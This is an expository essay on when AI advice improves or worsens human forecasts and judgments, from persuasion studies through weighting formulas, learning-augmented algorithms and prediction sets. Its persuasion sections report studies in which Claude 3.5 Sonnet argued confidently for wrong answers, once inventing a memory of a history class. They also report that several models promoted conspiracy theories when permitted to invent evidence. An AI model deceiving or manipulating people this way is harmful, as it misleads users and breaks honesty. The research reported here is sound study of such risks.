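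*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a worse assistant helped in a different way. It asked 300 novices to judge how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. Some saw well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 90% happened 90% of the time, and others saw probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate model. Only the cautious version improved people's calibration, because it taught them to avoid extreme probabilities. It did not make them better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. The poor forecasting assistant was overconfident instead, so this result gives no reason to expect its users to learn good habits from it.

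### A model that argues for the wrong answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that sometimes had a particular falsehood to promote, whereas the poor assistant had only hidden its bias. Philipp Schoenegger also helped lead this study. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and could win a bonus for accuracy. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for successful persuasion or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

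Because the draw was random, questions with right and wrong advice were equally hard on average. The group working alone is the baseline. A follow-up used the language model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the quiz's forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The switching rates in the table come from applying the model described earlier to the published accuracies.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With right advice | With wrong advice | B (points) | H (points) | s_R | s_W |
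|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 12.2 | 15.1 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 8.3 | 17.5 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Claude did slightly more harm when it argued for wrong answers than good when it argued for right ones. But people working alone were usually right, so their accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. When Liu and colleagues left out 12 questions that over 90% of people answered correctly alone, the gain rose to 15.3 points and the loss fell to 10.9. The switching rates, which account for the unequal room to rise and fall, show that people were about twice as likely to adopt Claude's advice when it was right as when it was wrong.

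The truth had an advantage, but greater persuasive skill did not increase it. Compared with the paid persuaders, Claude raised the benefit by a little over half and nearly doubled the harm. Each effect has a standard error of two to three points, so the data can't show that Claude's extra skill helped deception more than honesty, but there is no sign that it helped honesty more.

Claude's persuasiveness came partly from a confident style that worked whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which, in a statistical analysis, partly accounted for its success. While arguing that Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle*, it claimed to remember this from a history of science class. Quiz takers paired with Claude were 78.9% confident on average,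 compared with 66.5% for those working alone, but they were slightly less accurate when right and wrong advice were counted together.

People also got better at resisting false arguments during the quiz. The share of Claude's wrong advice that they followed fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear fall in the share of right advice they followed. But half of Claude's advice was deceptive, so they had far more chances to notice the deception than they would with an assistant that lies once in a hundred answers.

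### Forecasts were harder to judge than facts

For the quiz's forecasting questions, people predicted what would happen two weeks later, such as whether New York would be warmer than on the day of the quiz. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so persuaders saw the trend of the previous two weeks and treated its continuation as the right answer. The trend continued for 14 of the 18 questions. Liu and colleagues scored people's accuracy against what happened.

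On the questions that weren't forecasts, people without help were right roughly 80% of the time. Claude's benefit there was about 14 points and its harm about 19, which imply switching rates of about 0.7 for right advice and 0.24 for wrong advice. Since forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, subtraction gives a benefit of roughly 9 points and a harm of roughly 7 on the forecasts alone. People without help were right on only about half of the forecasts, so the switching rates there would be about 0.18 for right advice and 0.14 for wrong advice.

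These estimates rest on rounded figures, and the four trends that failed to continue weakened both effects. Still, the estimates suggest that people could often recognise a true statement about the past when somebody argued for it, but could hardly tell a good argument about the future from a bad one. For forecasts, an assistant's benefit therefore seems almost inseparable from the harm it does when it is wrong.

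### An instruction to use only true claims

If people can't filter out deception, a developer can try to restrict what the model will argue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Their participants were Americans who were each unsure about a conspiracy theory they had chosen; 91% of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. GPT-4o argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and all of them rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

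Under ordinary safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. With an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. The instruction removed about 60% of the misleading effect and about 15% of the corrective one, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance. These are changes in belief, not accuracy, but the effects are separable in the sense used here.

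Some of the protection came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to, and often argued against it instead. When it did comply, the increase in belief was still about 64% of what it had been before, partly because the model chose true facts that left a false impression, which checking each claim separately would miss.

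The instruction protects people only if whoever controls the model chooses to include it. Costello and colleagues also tested four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Developers can evidently build in resistance to such requests, but several leading models lacked it in early 2026.

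Corrections worked well when they came immediately. One participant thought it 49% likely that the government used aircraft trails to control behaviour. That estimate rose to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the false claims. On average, corrections left people's belief lower than it had been at the start. Outside an experiment, somebody has to discover that the assistant lied before its claims can be corrected.

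### Forecasting with current models

GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and AI forecasting has improved greatly since 2023. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, finds several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Most people will therefore forecast better on average if they follow a leading model than if they ignore it, but they will also adopt its errors when they follow it.

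*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people working with an AI against Polymarket, a market where traders bet real money on events. Most participants either deferred to the model and matched its accuracy, or used it to confirm a guess they had already made and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned alongside it and did as well as the market or better. This suggests that some people can improve on a current model's forecasts, but the study was a pilot. We also can't tell from a person's average accuracy whether she caught the model's worst forecasts or improved its ordinary ones.

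Liu and Sinchaisri tried to offset an AI's errors without relying on the user to notice them. In their game, a company's forecasting system had advance information about the error in a player's personal AI, and skewed its own recommendation by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, it went 20 too low when the personal AI was 20 too high. This deliberately wrong advice reduced the average error of people's final forecasts compared with unadjusted advice. But the method requires knowing the other AI's error in advance, and a person who consults only the company's system would, in this example, get a forecast that is 20 too low.

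## Combining a person's forecast with a machine's by formula

Another way to protect forecasters from a machine's errors is to spare them from judging its forecasts. The person and the machine forecast separately, and a formula combines the results. The machine's arguments can't mislead the person because she never sees them, so the benefit and the harm depend on the formula instead.

### A fixed rule can do worse than either forecaster

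The obvious formulas are to average the two probabilities or to follow whichever forecaster is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) studied fixed rules like these, which turn the probabilities from two or more calibrated forecasters into a yes-or-no answer. They proved that any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate forecaster, unless it in effect always follows the same one.

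The following 35 cases show how this can happen. The last four columns count right answers, treating any probability above 50% as a yes.

| Cases | A says | B says | Event happens | A | B | Average of A and B | Rule that knows the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 10% | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | Yes | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 27 | 10% | 10% | No | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
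| 35 | | | | 30 | 30 | 27 | 35 |

Forecasters A and B are both calibrated. A gives a 60% chance five times and a 10% chance thirty times, and the event happens in three cases of each kind. The same is true of B. Alone, each is right in 30 of the 35 cases. They disagree in six cases, and the event happens in all six. The average of their forecasts in those cases is 35%, which counts as a no, so averaging is wrong each time and is right in only 27 cases overall. Following the more confident forecaster gives the same result, because 10% is further from 50% than 60% is.

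If A is the person and B the machine, averaging their forecasts has no benefit on the 30 cases the machine gets right, because the person alone and the average are each right on 27 of them. On the five cases the machine gets wrong, the person alone is right on three and the average on none, a harm of 60 percentage points. A different rule, which answers yes when the two disagree and no when they agree, is right in every case.

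The pattern is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show how often such patterns occur. But something like it could arise if each forecaster detected a danger that the other missed, and both responded to the same false alarm.

The proof constructs bad cases for any rule that doesn't always follow one forecaster. Such a rule must contradict A for some pair of forecasts and contradict B for some pair. Averaging contradicts A when A forecasts 60% and B forecasts 10%, because the average is 35% and the rule predicts that the event won't happen. The construction starts with three cases like this in which the event does happen, so the rule is wrong. It then adds two cases to make A calibrated, in which A forecasts 60%, B forecasts 0% and the event doesn't happen. It adds 27 more to make B calibrated, in which B forecasts 10%, A forecasts 0% and the event doesn't happen. Over these 32 cases, A is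 right 30 times, while B and the rule are each right 29 times. Swapping A and B gives another 32 cases, in which B is right 30 times and A and the rule are each right 29 times. Over all 64 cases, A and B are each right 59 times and the rule 58. Peng and colleagues show that the same construction works for other rules and any number of forecasters.

The theorem allows one exception, which is that a rule can safely follow a calibrated forecaster whose forecast is exactly 0% or 100%, because nothing the others know could overturn it. A person could therefore make every decision except those where the machine's forecast is 0% or 100%. A forecast of 95% isn't enough, because calibration only describes the average over all of a forecaster's 95% forecasts. In the table, A's 60% forecasts are calibrated overall, but the event they refer to always happens when B's forecast is 10% and never when it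 is 60%. Few forecasts are certain, although a machine-checked proof about a program comes close.

Much of the trouble comes from requiring a yes-or-no answer. The Brier score instead averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A and B each score 0.111 on the 35 cases, and the average of their forecasts scores 0.101. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, averaging can never do worse than the less accurate forecaster. But a doctor still has to decide whether to operate, and averaging can move a probability closer to the truth yet leave it on the wrong side of 50%.

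### What feedback buys

The theorem concerns rules that are not updated after results come in. A program could instead give the machine's forecast a weight w and the person's a weight 1 − w, then update the weights by Bayes' rule after each outcome. If the machine's forecast is 80% and the person's is 60%, equal weights give a combined forecast of 70%. If the event happens, the machine's weight rises from 50% to 57%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 33%.

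Logarithmic loss is the score that suits this method. It is −ln of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave that outcome 90% loses 0.105, compared with 0.693 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Over any number of questions, the program's total loss exceeds the person's by at most −ln(1 − w) and the machine's by at most −ln w, where w is the machine's starting weight.

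The derivation takes only a few lines. Let f_1 and m_1 be the probabilities that the person and the machine gave to the actual outcome of question 1, and let w_1 = w. The combined forecast gave that outcome the probability

q_1 = w_1·m_1 + (1 − w_1)·f_1

Bayes' rule then gives the person a new weight in proportion to how well she predicted the outcome:

1 − w_2 = (1 − w_1)·f_1/q_1

Rearranging this gives

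q_1 = f_1·(1 − w_1)/(1 − w_2)

In the same way, q_2 = f_2·(1 − w_2)/(1 − w_3), and so on. When we multiply these equations together, every weight cancels except the first and the last:

q_1·q_2·…·q_T = f_1·f_2·…·f_T × (1 − w)/(1 − w_last)

The last denominator is at most 1, so the left side is at least (1 − w) times the product of the person's probabilities. Taking −ln of both sides turns the products into total losses:

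program's total loss ≤ person's total loss − ln(1 − w)

The same steps with the machine's weight give the other limit. With w = 0.5, both limits are 0.693 in total, however many questions there are. If the weights instead stay fixed at 0.5, the combined forecast can give the outcome little more than half the probability that the person gave it, so its loss can exceed hers by nearly 0.693 on every question.

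Suppose the machine keeps giving only 10% to what then happens, while the person gives it 70%.

| Question | Machine's weight | Combined forecast | Excess over person's loss | Excess with fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0.113 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 68.8% | 0.017 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 69.8% | 0.002 | 0.560 |

After twenty such questions, the program with learned weights is still only 0.693 behind the person, while the one with fixed weights is 11.2 behind. The derivation makes no assumption about why the machine is wrong, so the limit also holds for a machine that tries to mislead.

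The starting weight sets the tradeoff between the two limits. If the machine starts with a weight of 0.01, the program's total loss can exceed the person's by at most 0.01 and the machine's by at most 4.6. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on the number of questions. If the machine's loss is lower than the person's by 0.05 per question, the machine leads by 50 after 1,000 questions, and the program keeps about 45 of that lead. Over a series this long, the benefit can clearly be separated from the harm. After 20 questions, the machine leads by 1, and the program has gained only 0.02 because the machine's weight is still small.

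These limits apply to the total and don't protect against a single wrong answer. Suppose good forecasts have raised the machine's weight from 50% to 99.9%, and it then gives a 1% chance to something that happens and that the person thought 90% likely. The combined forecast is about 1.1%, and its penalty is 4.4 more than the person's own forecast would have received. The combined forecast is still ahead of hers overall, because its earlier lead was 6.2, but that lead doesn't help much if the bad forecast concerned the decision that mattered most.

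The method also needs outcomes to become known before the next forecasts are due. If someone makes twenty forecasts on the same day, the weights can't change until the results arrive, and with equal weights the excess could approach 13.9. The weights never change for questions whose answers nobody learns.

The person must also make her forecast before seeing the machine's. If she sees it first and adjusts her forecast towards it, the program still can't do much worse than the forecast she enters, but that forecast already contains some of the machine's error. The comparison also leaves out any loss from her taking less care once she knows the machine's forecast will be combined with hers.

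Learned weights ensure that the program does nearly as well as the better forecaster, but not that it beats both. In the 35 cases above, A and B have equally good records, so their weights end where they began and the program never learns that disagreement means yes. A designer could add a third source, a tally of how often the event has happened after each combination of forecasts. With more sources, the program's loss exceeds each source's loss by at most −ln of that source's starting weight. If the person starts at 0.98 and the other two sources at 0.01 each, the program's loss can exceed hers by at most 0.02, and the program can still learn the pattern if there is one.

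### What remains of the trade-off under other scores

These small limits depend on logarithmic loss, which rewards a program for blending two probabilities. Some of the trade-off returns when a program must follow one source or the other. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) studies programs that divide their weight among several sources. Each source earns between 0 and 1 per question, and the program earns the weighted average, which amounts to choosing a source at random according to the weights. The paper measures how far a program falls short of the best source and of the average of all sources, and calls each shortfall regret.

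Suppose A is right on every odd-numbered question and B on every even-numbered one. Over 10,000 questions, each scores 5,000 points, and so does a program that always weights them equally. An ordinary learning program shifts weight towards whichever source was just right, which will be wrong on the next question. If it shifts 0.01 each time, it scores 0.01 less than the equal-weight program on each of the 5,000 pairs of questions, or 50 less in total.

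Even-Dar and colleagues proved that some such loss is unavoidable. If a program's shortfall against the best source grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, then in the worst case its shortfall against the average grows at least as fast as that square root. For a wide class of standard programs, the product of the two shortfalls grows at least in proportion to the number of questions. A program already at that limit can make one shortfall ten times smaller only by letting the other become ten times larger, which is the kind of proportional trade-off we would expect if benefit and harm were linked.

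Other programs are not bound by the frontier. One of them, Phased Aggression, begins with nearly all its weight on a chosen benchmark, which can be the person alone. When the best source pulls far enough ahead of the benchmark, the program restarts and doubles the weight on an ordinary learning method. Gains from earlier phases therefore cover anything the new phase could lose relative to the benchmark, apart from a small initial amount. If the ordinary method never falls more than R short of the best source, Phased Aggression falls at most 1 short of the benchmark and at most 2R(log R + 1) short of the best source.

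With the person as benchmark, the expected harm is at most one right answer over the whole series, but the program learns more slowly. Suppose the machine is right 20 percentage points more often than the person. If R is 100 over 10,000 questions, the program could get about 1,500 fewer right answers than the machine, which is most of the machine's lead of 2,000 over the person. If R is 1,000 over a million questions, the shortfall could be about 22,000, but the lead would be 200,000. Benefit and harm are again separable over a long enough series, though the series has to be much longer than under logarithmic loss.

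Feedback also makes it possible to meet the standard that Peng and colleagues showed fixed rules cannot meet. A simple program from Even-Dar and colleagues gives two sources equal weight until one leads the other by 2R, then starts an ordinary learning method. In expectation, the program never does worse than the less accurate source and never falls more than 2R short of the more accurate one.

### Counting shared information twice

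How to combine two forecasts depends on how much evidence they share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After a flag from either one, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83%. But if both read the same X-ray and always agree, the second flag adds no information, and the chance stays at 6.5%. Averaging the two forecasts would give 6.5% in either situation.

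People seem prone to treating shared evidence as independent, according to earlier experiments that Amin and colleagues cite. In their model, a person and a machine each see some of the many small, equally reliable clues about a quantity. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person has also seen. She knows how accurate the machine is, but combines its estimate with hers as if they had no clues in common.

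Suppose a person bases her forecast on 12 reports and a machine uses 4, including 3 that she has read. A forecast from any single report would have an expected squared error of 1, so the average of her 12 has an error of 1/12, or 0.083. Averaging all 13 distinct reports would reduce this to 0.077. Instead, she combines the two forecasts with weights of 12 and 4, which counts the 3 shared reports twice and raises her error to 0.086. The machine's forecast makes hers less accurate, even though the machine made no mistake and used a report she had not read.

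In general, let c, f and m be the precision of what she believed beforehand, of her own evidence and of the machine's estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the expected squared error. If o is the overlap and S = c + f + m, her expected squared error with the machine's advice is

1/S + 2·o·m/S²

Without the advice, it is 1/(c + f). Comparing the two shows that the advice helps whenever she already has less than half of the machine's information. With more overlap, it helps only if m is greater than (2o − 1)(c + f). In the example, the overlap is 75%, so the machine would need more than 6 reports' worth of information for its advice to help, but it has only 4.

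Amin and colleagues also compare the assisted person with the machine alone. When the machine has read 100 reports, including all 12 that the person has read, its error alone is 0.0100. The assisted person's error is higher, at 0.0108, because she counts her 12 reports twice. Amin and colleagues conclude that as long as people keep double-counting shared evidence, a good enough machine will eventually do better without them. When the overlap is very high, the person and machine together never do better than the better of the two alone.

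This differs from the case of the rational user described earlier, who never expects advice to make her less accurate. She has to know how the machine's evidence relates to hers, and in practice hardly anyone does. A formula can weight the two forecasts correctly if its designer knows the overlap in evidence or can estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. The model simplifies by treating the overlap in a given field as roughly constant while machines improve. That would stop being true if machines gained access to new kinds of evidence, such as a physical examination.

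### Human crowds and language models

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested learned weights on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. Each question already had an outside forecast, usually from a prediction market or a crowd of forecasters, and in about a tenth of cases from statistical models. Four fairly weak language models then made their own forecasts without seeing it and without searching the web. For a single model, the formula moves the outside forecast g part of the way towards the model's forecast f:

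combined forecast = g + k(f − g)

The best value of k depends on whether the model's past disagreements pointed towards the truth. If y is the outcome, then

k = −E[(f − g)(g − y)]/E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over past questions. If the model's disagreements are unrelated to the outside forecast's errors, k is zero and the formula ignores the model, however accurate it is. If they usually point the wrong way, k is negative and the formula moves away from the model. Tiwari and colleagues estimated separate weights for each source of outside forecasts, using only questions whose outcomes were already known, and relied on an overall estimate where a source had little history.

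*AIA Forecaster* reports two more comparisons with prediction markets. Its AI system searches for news and combines ten forecasts of its own. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Questions | AI alone | Outside forecast alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, all sources | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| *AIA Forecaster* (2025), heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
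| *AIA Forecaster*, markets in the ForecastBench test | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

In the top two rows, the AI was less accurate than the outside forecast, but adding the AI's forecast still improved it. Tiwari and colleagues measured an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9). In the bottom row, the AI was more accurate than the market price. Combining the two scored 0.004 worse than the AI alone, while the market price alone scored 0.022 worse.

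The models helped most on questions where few people had participated. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the formula moved the forecast about 20% of the way towards the models' forecast, compared with 3% in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was close to zero. A safe formula should behave this way, mostly leaving a forecast alone when the models have little to add.

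The evidence is still inconclusive. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was about the same size, but chance could explain it. The models also made their forecasts after the events. The researchers used only questions dated after the models' training data ended, but they can't completely rule out that some answers leaked to the models.

The same study shows why the two forecasts should be made separately. The models became more accurate when the researchers showed them the outside forecast first, but combining their forecasts with it then brought only about half as much improvement. The correlation between the two forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84, so the models had less to add. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models likewise became 17% to 28% more accurate after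 seeing the median human forecast. Showing a model the outside forecast therefore makes sense mainly when the model's forecast will be used alone.

Combining forecasts can also fail to improve on the better forecaster when one side is much better. In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked managers, investors and language models to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while people's ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. No combination of people and models that the researchers tried beat the best model. Thirty projects is a small sample, and it would take far more outcomes to learn how much weight to give each forecaster.

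A human crowd's accuracy depends on how its members pool their knowledge. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average of many models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of a human prediction market. Earlier work had found such an average about as accurate as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd forecast without interacting, whereas traders in a market keep responding to one another. The strongest systems do much better than a plain average of models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap chance could easily explain, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more bots indiscriminately did not help.

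Machines tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces the squared error by about 15%. At a correlation of 0.2, which Spiro cites as typical for people, the reduction would be 53%. The comparison with people is rough, because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. For example, two forecasters who independently say 50% about a coin toss always make identical errors.

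Combining different models can still improve forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations mixed accurate models whose forecasts differed, and that Grok 4 contributed more than its share because it agreed less with the others. People can provide the same kind of difference. Abels and Lenaerts (2025) found that mixed groups of people and models, with 2 to 16 members, beat groups of only people or only models.

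That advantage would shrink if people began to consult the same models before forecasting. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those the models later produced, but the crowd's general movement towards the truth could explain the whole shift. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. The "after" forecasts also came from early 2023, when few forecasters were probably consulting chatbots regularly.

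## Methods with an adjustable limit on harm

Learned weights limit the total harm over a long series of forecasts, but someone who faces a decision only once has no earlier outcomes to learn from. Some algorithms limit the harm even then. Their designer chooses in advance how bad the result may be if the advice is wrong, and that choice determines how much good advice can help. Other methods narrow a person's options to a short list and limit how often the list leads her to a wrong answer when she would have been right without it.

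### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists often judge a decision made under uncertainty by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost that someone who knew the future could have achieved. For an algorithm that takes advice, they calculate two such ratios. Consistency is the highest ratio when the advice is exactly right. Robustness is the highest ratio for any advice, including advice that is wrong once, wrong repeatedly or meant to mislead. Lower numbers are better for both.

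The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and who doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she knew, she would rent if it were fewer than 100 days and otherwise buy at once. Without advice, her best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on the 100th. If she stops skiing before then, she has paid the least possible. If she continues, she pays $199 instead of $100, just under twice the minimum.

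Now suppose she has a forecast of the season's length. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rule from 2018 with a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, she buys on day 100λ. If it is for fewer, she waits until day 100/λ to buy. A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. She pays at most 1 + λ times the ideal cost when the forecast is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times when it is wrong.

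| λ | Buys on day, if forecast is long | Buys on day, if forecast is short | Highest cost when right | Highest cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 × ideal | 2 × ideal |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 × ideal | 3 × ideal |
| 0.2 | 20 | 500 | 1.2 × ideal | 6 × ideal |

If λ is 0.5 and the forecast is for a long season, she spends $49 on rent and then $100 on skis, for a total of $149. If the season is long, that is 1.49 times the lowest possible cost. If the season ends on the day she buys, she could have rented throughout for $50, so she has paid 2.98 times the lowest possible cost.

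Without advice the limit is 2, so we can treat a reduction below 2 as benefit and an increase above 2 as harm. At λ = 0.2, the benefit is 0.8 and the harm is 4. At λ = 0.5, the benefit is 0.5 and the harm is 1. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore removes three quarters of the harm but only three eighths of the benefit, so by this measure they are separable. But the harm is always 1/λ times the benefit, so as λ approaches 1 the two fall by nearly the same amount, and both are zero at λ = 1.

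These figures are worst-case ratios. In dollars, a skier who buys on day 20 and then stops skiing overspends by $99, the same as one who buys on day 50 and then stops. A designer who cares more about dollars than ratios might therefore choose a different setting, or use one λ for long forecasts and another for short ones.

### Why the skier can't do better

Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that no deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off when the purchase price is high. Two earlier papers had reached the same result. To follow their argument, suppose the forecast is for a very long season, and the skier wants to pay at most 1.5 times the ideal if the forecast is right. She can then spend at most $50 on rent, so she must buy by day 51. If the season ends on the day she buys, she has paid $150 for 51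 days, or 2.94 times the ideal. Buying earlier raises this ratio. At higher purchase prices, rounding to whole days matters less and the ratio approaches 3.

The skier can lower both limits on her expected cost by choosing the purchase day at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. For high prices, the limits become λ/(1 − e^−λ) when the forecast is right and 1/(1 − e^−λ) when it is wrong. At λ = 0.5, these are about 1.27 and 2.54, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the deterministic rule. Wei and Zhang proved that this trade-off can't be improved either, so a skier who wants a lower limit for right forecasts must still accept a higher one for wrong forecasts.

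Other problems have milder trade-offs. Suppose one machine has two jobs of unknown length, and the aim is to minimise the sum of their finishing times. Without predictions, giving each job half the machine's time keeps the sum to at most 4/3 of the minimum. With predicted lengths, an algorithm by Wei and Zhang can come as close as we like to the minimum when the predictions are right, and never exceeds twice the minimum when they are wrong. The trade-off is no longer mild when there are many jobs. With ten jobs, if an algorithm achieves the minimum whenever the predictions are right, its sum can be ten times the minimum when they are wrong.

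### Searching a sorted list from a hint

A wrong forecast hurts the skier because she learns of the mistake only after buying the skis, but a program searching a sorted list can discover a bad hint almost immediately. Finding a name among a million normally takes at most 20 comparisons, since each one halves the part of the list where the name could be. Some databases use a model to predict an entry's position and start the search there.

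Suppose the program first compares the name with the entry at the predicted position, which shows whether to look earlier or later. It then checks the entries 1, 2, 4, 8 places away in that direction, and so on, until it passes the name. Finally, it uses repeated halving to search between the last two places it checked.

| Error in the hint | Comparisons needed, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 10 places | 9 |
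| 1,000 places | 21 |
| Nearly the whole list | 40 |
| No hint used | 20 |

In the worst case, the program needs about twice as many comparisons as a normal search, with about 20 to get past the name and another 20 to find it. The designer can lower this limit by making the program abandon the hint sooner. If it does so after five steps and then searches the whole list normally, it needs at most 26 comparisons, 6 more than the normal search's maximum of 20. When the hint is within 16 places of the name, the program still needs at most 9, which is 11 below that maximum.

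The hint can slow the program down but can't make it return the wrong entry. Zhao and colleagues treat these searches as a related subject for a similar reason, since the aim is to save running time and every decision can be reversed. The comparisons protect against a wrong hint, much as an automatic check on code protects a programmer who accepts every suggestion.

### Advice that is nearly right

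Consistency applies only when advice is exactly right, which forecasts rarely are. Benomar and Perchet (2025) show in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that a tiny error can sometimes cause the full worst case. Their example is a search along a line, like looking for a lost key on a long, straight road without knowing how far away it is or in which direction. Without advice, the best deterministic method is to walk out and back in alternating directions, doubling the distance each time, which keeps the total walk to at most nine times the distance to the key.

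Suppose a friend thinks the key is 100 metres to the east. The searcher can choose the lengths of her trips so that one of them turns round exactly there. The earlier, shorter trips add up to about 200 metres, so if the friend is right, the searcher finds the key after walking about 300 metres, three times the ideal. If the friend is wrong, the searcher still walks at most nine times the ideal. At first sight, the hint helps a lot and does no harm.

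But if the key is at 101 metres, she turns back one metre short of it. She returns to the start, walks 200 metres west and back, and reaches the key only after about 900 metres in total, so an error of 1% removes the entire benefit.

The remedy is to aim somewhat beyond the predicted spot, by a random amount. With one setting of Benomar and Perchet's method, the limit on her average walk rises from 3 times the ideal to 4 times when the hint is exactly right. When the hint is 1% too short, the limit is about 4.2 times the ideal instead of nearly 9, and the overall worst case stays at 9. She gives up some of the benefit of a perfect hint so that she keeps most of it when the hint is slightly wrong.

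The skier's rule already has some of this protection. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 101, waiting beyond day 100 saves her from buying skis for two days' use. Benomar and Perchet found that skiing rules can have the same consistency and robustness but differ in how much small forecast errors worsen their results. The rules least affected by small errors do worse on average under Benomar and Perchet's assumptions about how often the forecast points to the right decision.

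### Short lists that can omit the right answer

These algorithms limit the harm to someone who follows a rule exactly. When a person makes the final judgment, a designer can limit that person's options instead. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a person a short list of possible answers and require her to choose from it. The fact-checking experiments showed people two candidate answers but did not require them to choose one, and offered no guarantee.

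A classifier scores every possible answer and shows the person a list of the top answer plus any others whose scores exceed a threshold. If the threshold is very high, the list has only one answer for her to confirm, and if it is zero, the list includes every answer, so she is effectively working alone.

Straitouri and colleagues turn counterfactual harm into a quantity. Let r be 1 if the person is right alone and 0 if she is wrong, and let r′ be the same for the answer she would have given with the list. The harm in a case is the expected value of

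max(0, r − r′)

If the user was wrong without the list, the harm is zero. If she was right without it, the harm is the probability that the list would have made her wrong. The designer limits the average harm over all cases.

Nobody can observe the same person answering the same question for the first time both with and without a list. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that anyone who would pick the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. A person working alone is choosing from all the possible answers, so under this assumption a list that contains the right answer never harms anyone. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the right answer. The designer can count these cases before anyone uses the system, using answers people gave alone.

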